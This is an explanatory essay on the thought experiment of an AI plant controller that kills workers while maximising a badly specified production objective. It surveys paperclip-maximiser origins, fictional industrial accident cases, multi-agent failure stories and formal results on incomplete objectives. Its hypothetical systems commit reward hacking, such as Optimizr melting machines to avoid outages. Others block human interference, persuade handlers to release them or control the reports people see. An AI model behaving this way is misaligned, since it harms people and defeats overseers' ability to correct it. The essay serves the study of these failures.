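# The AI plant controller that kills by pursuing a badly specified goal: the scenario and its assumptions

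## The scenario and the assumptions it rests on

The AI plant controller is a thought experiment in AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. An AI system runs a factory, a power station or another industrial process, and people die because it competently pursues a goal that leaves out something they need. Suppose a steelworks melts scrap in electric furnaces. The furnaces give off carbon monoxide, and large fans clear it from the hall where the crew work. The site can draw at most 100 megawatts from the grid, and the fans use two of them. The owners install an AI controller and set it to maximise tonnes of steel per day. To free power for the furnaces, the controller turns down the yard lights, the office heating and then the fans. If a tonne takes 400 kilowatt-hours to melt, the two megawatts from the fans can melt another five tonnes an hour. This raises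 the day's tonnage, which is all the goal covers, but carbon monoxide builds up in the hall and kills the crew.

The plant has to be highly automated. If tomorrow's output depended on the crew, killing them would reduce it, and a controller that predicted this would keep the fans running for that reason alone.

The scenario does not require the controller to be conscious or hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that popular accounts of a machine that wakes up and turns on its creators add assumptions that are not needed to explain how the harm happens. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that an agent with the wrong goal should be expected to do less damage than an equally capable agent that aims to do damage. They compare the first agent to people who unintentionally harm animals by cutting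 down a rainforest. A malicious controller at the steelworks would look for the settings that killed the most people, while the controller in the scenario has no reason to cause further harm once slowing the fans no longer increases steel output.

### The basic terms

A controller reads sensors and sets valves, speeds or setpoints to steer a process. A setpoint is a target value, such as a furnace temperature, that simpler equipment then holds. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes how sensors send measurements to the controller, which calculates adjustments and sends them to actuators such as valves, breakers and motors. The sensors then measure the resulting change in the process, and the cycle repeats.

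Most controllers of this kind involve no AI and do narrow tasks, but the scenario needs one with a broader job. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief built around fictional cases, describes a computer chip factory that has just switched to such a controller. The factory's old software took precise commands, such as speeding up a particular belt when a backlog forms. The new software, Optimizr, takes a high-level goal such as better energy efficiency, runs thousands of simulations a minute to find the best way to reach it, and sends the instructions to the machines itself.

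The objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, researchers call it the reward function. The idea is older than AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (Russell, 2022) points out that control theorists minimise a cost function, which is the same as maximising its negative. The steelworks controller's objective is tonnes per day, and a boiler controller's might be steam produced per unit of fuel.

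Designers seldom manage to write down everything they care about, so they supply a proxy objective, a stand-in for what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one across the situations and actions that some existing way of operating produces. Tonnage is a proxy in this sense at the steelworks, because under the human operators, who never touched the fans, days with more steel were better for the owners. But the correlation holds only for that way of operating. A system that optimises the proxy hard can end up in situations that the operators never created, where the proxy and the true reward can stop correlating.

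Misspecification is the difference between the proxy objective and what the designers want. If the owners care about tonnes of steel $T$ and deaths $D$, what they want is roughly

$$U = T - cD$$

where $c$ is a very large number. The controller maximises $T$ alone, so a whole term is missing. The term could also be present and wrong, because $c$ is too small or because the gas sensor that stands in for $D$ hangs in the one corner of the hall with a draught. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering to AI, has separate entries for an AI that optimises only some of the intended goals and for one that ranks the goals in the wrong order. In either case the AI fails to carry out some of the commands it receives.

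A side effect is a change in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises, such as carbon monoxide in the furnace hall. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but it may not be feasible to list everything else in the room that the robot might break. Arnold and Toner describe an industrial case in which a utility's software, OptiVolt2, shifts generation between power stations to earn as much as it can from changing electricity prices. During a long heat wave, it rapidly ramps the turbines up and down and makes huge profits. Its algorithm does not account for wear, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines fail, causing blackouts.

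Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Optimizr, the chip factory software, does this when the managers set it to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line for the quarter. It sends an odd series of commands to the factory's six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million, and they overheat and melt down. Without them there are no chips to package, so the packaging line never starts and has no unplanned outages. OptiVolt2, by contrast, earned the profits its owners wanted but wrecked something else in the process.

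*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more broadly, for any case in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. That would include the steelworks and the turbines. The narrower sense is probably more useful to a plant engineer, because the two kinds of fault need different repairs. An objective that leaves out the air supply needs a new term, while the packaging target needs a better measure of something it already includes.

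Even a correctly specified objective may not prevent this kind of failure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes misspecification from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and safety testing but different behaviour in use. The steelworks' engineers might penalise bad air but train the controller in a simulator where a breeze always blows through the hall. Opening the doors always clears the air there, so the controller may therefore learn to open doors rather than to keep the air clean. On a still day, it would then open the doors and slow the fans, letting bad air build up.

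Many lethal accidents involving AI fall outside the scenario. In another of Arnold and Toner's cases, the system has a sound objective but receives bad data. A chemical company installs a model that identifies when the plant can safely open its exhaust vents. A windstorm disrupts several sensors, but the system keeps indicating that venting is safe. The operators leave the vents open through an unscheduled production run, and a cloud of chlorine drifts towards the city.

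### The plant-scale and world-scale versions

The scenario has two versions that differ greatly in scale. In the plant-scale version, the harm is an accident at one site or on one network, as in the steelworks, the chip factory and the blackouts. In the world-scale version, the system takes over resources far beyond the plant and destroys humanity. The best-known example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), in which a superintelligence turns the whole earth into paperclip factories.

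The gap between them is enormous, and the literature on AI systems escaping human control contains little about the lower end. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. They note that extinction may be somewhat over-represented because its cost is easier to estimate than that of the other outcomes. The lowest estimate among the 12 is about $30 billion.

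They sort such events into three classes:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, below a threshold of roughly $1.4 billion that they adapt from a US government risk assessment.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** maximally severe and permanent, such as extinction.

A controller that suffocated a shift of steelworkers would probably count as a Deviation under that scale, because the classes measure economic consequence. A fatal accident at one plant can be a disaster for everyone near it without counting as a national event.

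A convincing case for the plant-scale scenario therefore gives little support by itself to the world-scale one. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people live scattered across the globe in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The claim that an AI could cause severe disruption is much weaker.

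### The six assumptions

The steelworks crew would die in the way described only if the first five assumptions were all true. The sixth is needed only for the world-scale version.

1. The objective omits or mismeasures something vital. The designers may have written it wrongly, or training may have instilled a different one from the one they wrote.
2. The system chooses actions by their predicted effect on that objective, and searches widely enough to find harmful ones.
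3. The system has the physical means to carry those actions out.
4. The error survives testing, and nobody corrects it once the system is in operation.
5. The protective layers fail or are under the controller's influence. A protective layer is a safeguard, such as an alarm, an automatic trip or a relief valve, that should work even if the controller does not.
6. The system can gain resources and defeat opposition beyond the plant.

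It is easy to read past the assumption about search. A thermostat acts on its surroundings and in a loose sense has a goal, but it compares no plans and predicts nothing. Connect one to the furnaces and it will switch them on and off by temperature forever without touching the fans, because nothing in its workings refers to fans. The steelworks controller does something closer to

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}[T \mid a]$$

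which means that out of a set $A$ of possible actions it picks the one with the highest expected tonnage. Whether anybody dies then depends on whether "slow the fans" is in $A$, and on whether the controller's predictions are good enough to show that slower fans mean more steel. How hard and how widely a system searches in this way is its optimisation pressure. The search also has to keep pushing in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, observe that the usual picture of misalignment assumes a system that remains a coherent optimiser over a long horizon, though they themselves expect AI accidents to come more from unpredictable misbehaviour.

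The controller's physical means depend partly on how its owners set it up. Stix and colleagues separate a system's deployment context (where and for whom it is used) from its affordances (the ways its surroundings let it affect the world) and its permissions (which of those affordances it has authority to use). At the steelworks, a network link to the fan motors is an affordance, and authority to slow them without an operator's approval is a permission. Without that permission, the controller can only request the change. Amodei and colleagues similarly note that software that only makes recommendations to people usually has limited potential for harm, whereas a machine that directly controls an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

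An error can get through testing because the test conditions never trigger it. If the steelworks tests its controller in a month when the grid has power to spare, the furnaces already have all the electricity they can use, so slowing the fans gains nothing and the controller leaves them on. The fault appears only when power is short. Arnold and Toner point out that modern AI systems face too many possible situations to test them all, and that checking a sample of decisions gives some confidence about average behaviour but not about extreme cases. After installation the safeguard is the operator, who may have learned to trust a system that is nearly always right, or may be too slow to intervene.

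These assumptions are not independent, so the risk can't be estimated by giving each a separate probability and multiplying. For example, the network link that lets the controller slow the fans might also let it change the gas alarm's settings. One design decision would then give the controller both a way to cause harm and a way to disable the alarm. Similarly, a wider search makes harmful actions easier to find and makes it more likely that some of them are actions no tester thought of.

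The plant-scale version needs only the first five assumptions, in fairly modest forms. The controller does not need general intelligence or plans that extend beyond the site. It also does not need to resist being switched off, because the gas can kill people before anyone thinks to switch the controller off.

The world-scale version needs all six assumptions, several of them in a stronger form. The system's search must cover actions that have nothing to do with running a plant, and its physical means must grow far beyond what the owners installed. The error must also go uncorrected even though many people have noticed it and are trying to stop the system. Different safeguards matter in this version. A relief valve is irrelevant to a system that runs the steelworks impeccably while it acquires resources elsewhere, so the relevant safeguards are whatever developers, companies and governments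 can do to interrupt it.

Bostrom assumes a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field and that quite possibly has no rival able to block it. Russell argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective can be expected to acquire resources and defend itself against interference, even if it has no wish for power as such, because both help it achieve the objective. This is usually called an instrumental incentive, a reason to do something only because it helps with another goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) bases its case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 on such incentives in agents much more intelligent than people. Even given such an incentive, Sienicki and Sienicki would ask for separate arguments that the harm spreads, that intervention fails, and that the survivors cannot recover.

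## Where the scenario came from and how its versions differ

The steelworks scenario combines an industrial setting with human deaths, which the published versions mostly keep separate. When the machine runs a factory or a power company, it usually wrecks equipment or the owner's finances. The versions where people die usually have it kill everyone, and by then it is doing nothing like running a plant.

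### Wiener's bottle factory and war machine

An early version comes from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so that its makers can always step in and change what it does. He pointed to learning programs for checkers, which after 10 to 20 hours of play and training could beat their programmers.

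His industrial example is a bottle factory. The owner programs it for maximum productivity, and it makes bottles until the unsold stock bankrupts him, but nobody dies. The example needs the first assumption, because the objective leaves out whether anyone will buy the bottles, and the fourth, because nobody corrects the error. It hardly needs the second, because a machine that ran at full speed without comparing plans would also ruin the owner.

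The factory example also fits poorly with Wiener's own explanation of the danger, which is speed. A machine may process its data faster than people can follow, so they may learn too late that they should have turned it off. He compares them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because his body sends him no information about its position. Similarly, people may be able to stop a machine but not know that they need to. But Wiener's factory owner finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier, which is plenty of time to notice a yard full of bottles, so he misses the problem because he isn't looking rather than because the machine is too fast.

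Wiener's military example suits the argument better, because the machine finds its own policy by search and could kill a whole nation. He thought learning machines would probably control the button in a push-button war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because gathering enough experience from real wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country is destroyed. It would not need to gain any power, because its owners would already have connected it to the weapons.

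Wiener also retells *The Monkey's Paw*, the W. W. Jacobs story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. This is the closest Wiener comes to describing a death in a factory, and a magic talisman causes it. He warns that we should "be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want. But he applies this warning only to machines whose action is too fast and irrevocable for us to interrupt, which excludes a bottle factory with an off switch and an attentive owner.

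### Paperclips in 2003

On 11 March 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, sent a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He wrote that, of the qualities under discussion, the hostile AIs that worried him had only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He described a capable machine with a goal, but didn't say there who chose the goal, how the machine would pursue it or who would die. In the same thread he gave AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as an example of something superhumanly effective, permanently hostile and not sentient.

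Bostrom published his paper that summer and used paperclips as an example in it twice. He first uses them to illustrate the claim that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, without explaining how the machine got its goal. He uses them again in his list of risks, where the well-meaning programmers of a superintelligence "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and it starts turning the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. He does not mention a factory manager or any deaths, although it is hard to see how anyone would survive.

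Bostrom describes the mistake briefly and spends much longer on why nobody could repair it. The step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, leaving almost no time to notice an error. Once the system existed, it could kill other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their attempts to interfere. Even if it were confined to an isolated computer with only a text link to the outside, it might persuade its handlers to release it. The superintelligence can therefore start with no physical means and acquire them, whereas the steelworks controller has the fans from the first day and never gets anything else.

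Nobody has settled whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom thought of paperclips first. Yudkowsky's message predates the first public appearance of Bostrom's paper by more than four months. Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, held from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and had posted it on his website by 5 August. But conference papers are usually due months in advance, so he may have written the passage before March. Bostrom cites two of Yudkowsky's texts but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. In 2023 he offered $200 for an even earlier message that he remembered writing, but nobody appears to have found it.

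That failure is weak evidence that the message never existed. One search of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded, dated the first paperclip discussion there to June 2004, but Yudkowsky (2004) was already arguing about paperclips on the list with Keith Henson on 15 February. Henson suggested that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic, start making report covers, or reconsider the whole idea of fastening papers together.

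Editors of the *Paperclip Maximizer* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, first credited the example to Bostrom's paper, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to Yudkowsky's message, according to the entry's edit history. The origin matters somewhat to the scenario itself, because the two men use the example to illustrate different failures. Bostrom's programmers specify the wrong goal, whereas Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a system that ends up with an arbitrary goal nobody gave it.

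Yudkowsky defends the example more fully in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript of the Harris conversation. He asks the listener to imagine that a visitor from another dimension offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would work out how to make enormous numbers of paperclips, and they would still grow food and do research because making paperclips would depend on both. A machine whose final goal was paperclips could plan just as well. He argues that this requires only a system that repeatedly works out which policy leads to the most paperclips and then carries it out. This is the second assumption, extended from actions involving furnaces and fans to all possible actions.

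### The factory manager of 2014

Bostrom added the factory in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In its eighth chapter, an AI "designed to manage production in a factory" has the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips, and converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into them. Later writers sometimes attribute the factory to the older paper. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, describes the thought experiment as being about a system told to improve a paperclip factory's output, then finishes the story with a quotation from the 2003 version, which had no such factory.

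The new setting makes the first assumption much easier to believe. According to the LessWrong entry, paperclips were an appealing example partly because hardly anyone would build an AI with that goal. The owner of a paperclip factory plausibly would, and the programmers' big mistake is then reduced to setting an ordinary production target with no upper limit.

The factory setting explains little of the rest of the story, however, because a system that manages a production line has access to wire, machines and orders but not an obvious way of taking over the Earth. Bostrom calls the failure infrastructure profusion, in which an AI diverts most resources to infrastructure for its goal at our expense. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains his argument that even a target of ten paperclips might not prevent it. He distinguishes this from perverse instantiation,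 in which the AI satisfies the words of its goal in a way that its programmers would hate. His example is an AI with the goal of making us smile, which paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent grins.

Both count as malignant failures. According to an Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies commentary on the chapter, that label depends on the AI having a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligences, so that even a minor error in its goal can have a malignant result. Bostrom accepts that there could also be many benign failures, and a factory AI that merely ordered far too much wire would presumably be one.

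LessWrong's version describes how the AI gets from one condition to the other. An AI of roughly human intelligence collects paperclips, earns money to buy more and begins to manufacture them. It also improves its own intelligence, because a more intelligent system would make more paperclips, until it is far beyond human level. In this version, the sixth assumption depends mostly on self-improvement. Yudkowsky told Harris that he would have put much more emphasis on self-improvement ten years earlier. He now thought that an AI might become dangerous with significantly less of it, and gave the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became superhuman at its games without understanding or redesigning itself in any deep way.

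### Versions closer to industry

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) has an example closer to process engineering. People ask a very capable system to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that quickly restores the water's normal pH, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and humanity slowly asphyxiates.

Losing a quarter of the oxygen in the air is probably not enough for the scenario to work. People at sea level would have roughly as much oxygen as people in Bogotá breathe now, at about 2,600 metres. Those who already live high in the Andes or the Himalayas would be in serious danger, but most of humanity would survive. Assuming a larger loss easily fixes the example.

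Russell's example is unusual because the machine kills everyone without seizing any resources or defeating any opponent. It can do this because the process it treats is the whole ocean in contact with the whole atmosphere. Extinction normally requires the sixth assumption, but this example does not. It depends heavily on the fourth instead, because people have to let a new reaction run across the planet without an adequate trial. A trial in a sealed tank of seawater with some air above it would show the oxygen falling.

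Arnold and Toner's cases stay at the scale of one company. They based most of their fictional accidents on real incidents and used only technology that existed in 2021 or probably soon would. They classify OptiVolt2 and Optimizr as specification failures and the chemical-vent case as a robustness failure.

The utility introduced OptiVolt2 after an accident with the original OptiVolt, which had received simulated data, released by mistake, showing a huge surplus of electricity. Within seconds, the original system had begun shutting down several power stations, which blacked out a region. OptiVolt2 detects and discards obviously erroneous data, but it wore out the turbines while responding to correct data. This failure involves hardly any search, because the company bought the software to ramp generation up and down to follow prices. A better planner might have avoided it. Broken turbines earn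 nothing, so a system that predicted wear and maximised profit over the whole year would have had an incentive to spare them, even with no separate term for wear in its objective. Arnold and Toner mention no deaths, but blackouts in the fifth week of an unprecedented heat wave would probably kill people who depend on air conditioning.

The Optimizr version, in which a meltdown bankrupts the chip company, depends far more on the second assumption. If Optimizr destroyed the lithography machines to keep the packaging line idle, its simulations must have predicted the meltdown. But those simulations run on plant schematics and sensor data, and the commands triggered a mechanical flaw that nobody had known about. Perhaps the schematics implied the flaw and no engineer had noticed. Optimizr is unlikely to have learned to cause the meltdown by trial and error, because it had only just gone into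 production and could not try again on a melted machine.

A planned shutdown of the packaging line for the whole quarter would also have met the target perfectly, and more easily, because the managers had asked for fewer *unplanned* outages. The story makes the most sense if Optimizr had no authority to schedule one.

In the brief's deadliest specification failure, navigation apps send drivers down side streets with light traffic during a wildfire near Los Angeles. The streets are empty because the neighbourhood has been evacuated, and the fire traps the cars. The routing software does not account for fire, just as the steelworks controller does not account for air, and it does its harm without an ingenious plan or resources of its own. This is arguably the closest of Arnold and Toner's cases to the steelworks.

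### Many systems in place of one controller

Two stories from the spring of 2021 involve many AI systems instead of a single machine. In *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes companies that use machine learning to run factories, warehouses and shipping, and then to design the factories. Soon people cannot understand why the designs work, so they judge the systems by results. Sometimes results that looked good turn out to be bad, so people correct the system and train its successors on judgements they make later, after more investigation.

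Each repair works for a while, but it also rewards systems for anything that will look good to later, more careful judges. The surest way to look good is to control what the cameras and reports show. Eventually the systems do this on a large scale, and people lose control of an economy that still appears to be doing well. The story therefore meets the fourth assumption in an unusual way, because people correct errors constantly and their corrections shape the final failure. Christiano did not offer the story as his central forecast. He expected alignment to be somewhat easier than in the story, society to be less competent and the outcome to be better.

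Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, tells a more commercial story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. It starts with software that recommends profitable decisions to managers. The managers find that it can manage their staff directly, and the most automated companies win business from the others. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more among themselves, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. By the time people are certain that these firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. Production depletes arable land, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity gradually dies out as a side effect, as it does in the steelworks story.

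Critch blames what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that keeps producing the same outcome whichever participants fill the roles in it. The owners of any one company can correct its objective, but this achieves very little because a less scrupulous competitor then takes its customers. A steelmaker faces a small version of this problem if it would gladly pay for ventilation but loses contracts to rivals who don't. Christiano objected, in the discussion under Critch's post, that the story depends on AI systems that fail to do what their owners want. If the systems served people, he argued, people could use them to protect their own interests, even under competition. In effect, the two disagree about whether competition can kill people when every controller does what its owner intends.

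All these versions share the first assumption, that the objective omits or mismeasures something vital. The table compares them on the other five assumptions. It leaves out Yudkowsky's 2003 message, which is too brief to classify.

| Version | Who dies | 2: Search | 3: Physical means | 4: Why the error persists | 5: Protective layers | 6: Power beyond the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle factory (1960) | Nobody | Hardly needed | Production line | Owner isn't looking | Not mentioned | Not needed |
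| War machine (1960) | Possibly a nation | Needed | Weapons | Too fast to stop | Not mentioned | Not needed |
| Paperclip superintelligence (2003) | Everyone, by implication | Needed | Acquired later | It blocks interference | Overpowered | Needed |
| Paperclip factory manager (2014) | Everyone, by implication | Needed | A factory, then the Earth | It blocks interference | Overpowered | Needed |
| Ocean treatment (2019) | Everyone | Needed | A catalyst in the sea | No adequate trial | Not mentioned | Not needed |
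| OptiVolt2 (2021) | Nobody mentioned | Hardly needed | Power stations | Wear builds up unnoticed | Not mentioned | Not needed |
| Optimizr (2021) | Nobody | Needed in a strong form | Links to factory machines | Meltdown takes minutes | Not mentioned | Not needed |
| Christiano's economy (2021) | Left vague | Needed | Automated industry | Results look good | Sensors under the systems' control | Needed, jointly |
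| Production web (2021) | Everyone, gradually | Needed | Automated firms | Competitors replace any firm that changes | Overpowered | Needed, jointly |

The fifth assumption gets the least attention, especially in the industrial versions. Large turbines normally have vibration monitors and automatic trips, and a lithography machine would very likely have a thermal cut-out. Arnold and Toner do not explain why this equipment did not act in time in their stories. Bostrom can pass over such details because his machine is powerful enough to defeat any safeguard.

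## How leaving safety out of the objective produces harm

An optimiser usually uses up as much as it can of any quantity its objective omits. A controller whose objective omits the air supply is therefore likely to deplete it consistently, rather than run the fans well on some days and badly on others. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

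### An invented plant with 100 units of power

A simplified steelworks, invented for this purpose, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its controller divides 100 units of power between production $p$ and ventilation $v$. Production releases carbon monoxide and ventilation removes it, so the gas level in the hall, in parts per million (ppm), is

$$g = \frac{10p}{v}$$

| Production $p$ | Ventilation $v$ | Gas $g$ (ppm) |
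|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 15 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 99 | 1 | 990 |

Many countries set the limit for a full working shift somewhere between 20 and 50 ppm, and several hours at 990 ppm can kill.

Suppose the objective is $p$ alone and the controller starts at $p = 60$. Moving one unit of power from the fans to the furnaces adds one to the objective and subtracts nothing, because the gas level is not part of the controller's calculation. The same is true at every setting up to 99, so the controller keeps moving power until $v$ is zero. The formula then divides by zero, but in a real hall the gas would keep building up while the furnaces ran.

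Most of the harm comes from the last few units moved. Moving the first 30 units raises the gas level by 75 ppm, and moving the next nine raises it by 900. A controller that searched less thoroughly and stopped at 90 would make about nine-tenths as much steel as one that reached 99, with about a tenth of the gas. Optimising harder can therefore make the plant far more dangerous for a small gain in output.

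### When the omitted quantity survives

Russell also used the word "often" when he made the same point in slides for a talk. The qualification matters because an optimiser has a reason to use up an omitted quantity only if that quantity competes with the rewarded one. In the invented plant, the two quantities compete for power. If the controller also chose the radio station in the canteen, the choice would not affect $p$, so the controller would have no reason to change the station or to leave it alone.

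The omitted quantity can also help production. Suppose the fans also cool the furnaces, which cut out if ventilation falls below 15 units. The controller then stops reducing ventilation at $v = 15$, which leaves about 57 ppm in the hall. It sets ventilation by what the furnaces need, so the crew would get enough only by luck.

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence, objects that a system is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, and no real system does. The objection has some force against untried actions. A controller unsure whether stopping the fans would damage the furnaces would have a reason to leave the fans some power. But uncertainty restrains a controller only when it concerns something the objective counts. The steelworks controller can know nothing about what carbon monoxide does to people and still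 be certain that an extra unit of power melts more scrap.

Another possible escape is to give the controller a target instead of asking for as much as possible. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods produce 10, efficient ones 15, and taking over the world to make widgets produces $10^{60}$. An AI that maximises widgets would prefer the takeover, while an AI with a target of 15 seems to have no reason to go beyond efficient production. But suppose its score for making $w$ widgets is $-(w-15)^2$. Its expected score is then

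$$-\mathrm{Var}(w) - (\mathbb{E}[w]-15)^2$$

so it also gains by making its output less variable. In the post, this leads to excess capacity, control of supply chains and the removal of any people who might get in the way.

That version needs an enormously powerful AI, but a plant-scale version could happen with only an unreliable electricity grid. Suppose the invented steelworks has a production target of $p = 60$, and a shortage cuts its electricity supply from 100 units to 65. The controller holds production at 60 and leaves five units for the fans, so the gas rises to 120 ppm. It takes the whole shortage from the fans because its objective penalises producing too little steel and ignores gas.

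### A general model of incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general version of Russell's claim. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits how much of these attributes a state $s$ of the world can contain at once, and each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. An AI agent, which the paper calls a robot, receives a proxy objective that covers only $J < L$ of the attributes. It then changes the world step by step, pushing the proxy towards its highest feasible value.

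If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, so the process would not have settled. Russell's claim depends on the attributes competing with each other, and the constraint guarantees that they do, because more of any attribute uses up room that the others could have had.

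An attribute at its floor may still be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which it is disastrous. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Second, the floor of some omitted attribute must be low enough. Then, for any utility level, however bad, a low enough floor means that optimising the proxy eventually takes the person below that level. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up. If every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and some technical conditions hold, the set is compact.

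*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) received a favourable meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, though the meta-review mentions doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and how transparent the conditions are. One reviewer put the theorem more simply: if there is no limit to how bad things can get, there is no limit to how badly a perfect optimiser will do. This is a fair summary, but somebody still has to find out how bad things can get in a given plant. If an electrician wires the invented steelworks so that the fans never draw less than 20 units, a controller that maximises $p$ can raise it only to 80, and the gas stops at 40 ppm. The crew would be breathing bad air, but they would probably survive.

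In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration, too, users lose something they valued, but the loss is limited. A recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer values all four equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement is five of each, for a total utility of 20. A proxy that covers only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. They find that total utility rises at first and later falls below its starting value, whichever two attributes the proxy covers.

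One of their remedies is for a person, at regular intervals, to either give the robot a new proxy objective or switch it off. If the robot can waste resources, this guarantees no improvement over switching it off immediately, because it might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only as much as needed to raise a rewarded one. If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small changes by this robot increase real utility, and the person can revise the proxy before the robot goes too far.

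The robot must not change the world faster than people can react, and it must not hinder their revisions to its objective. In the invented plant, a controller that moved one unit of power an hour would take 30 hours to raise the gas from 15 to 90 ppm, so somebody with a gas meter would have time to notice. If it moved 39 units in a second, the fans would almost stop before anyone could change the objective.

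Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. If the person also revises the proxy regularly, this can reach the best possible state. Each new proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one off against the other while leaving the rest unchanged. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The problem is easier for engineers who know what they left out, because they can add it back to the objective.

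### A price on gas or a limit on it

The engineers at the invented steelworks could charge the controller a price $k$ for each ppm of gas, so that it maximises $p - kg$. Substituting $p = 100 - v$ gives

$$100 - v - \frac{1000k}{v} + 10k$$

which is largest at $v = \sqrt{1000k}$. The result depends heavily on the price.

| Price $k$ | Ventilation $v$ | Production $p$ | Gas $g$ (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
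| 1 | 31.6 | 68.4 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 96.8 | 306 |

With the lowest of these penalties, the objective includes a safety term, but the crew still breathe gas at 306 ppm. An engineer who checked only whether the objective mentioned gas would miss this exposure.

Alternatively, the engineers could impose a hard limit, $g \le 20$. The controller then runs at $p \approx 66.7$ and $v \approx 33.3$. A penalty of about 1.11 per ppm of gas produces the same settings, so the two designs behave identically until conditions change. If the plant's supply doubles to 200 units, the controller with the penalty lets the gas rise to about 32 ppm, while the one with the limit keeps it at 20. Doubling the reward for each unit of production has the same effect on the gas level, and the engineers would have to double the penalty too to return it to 20 ppm.

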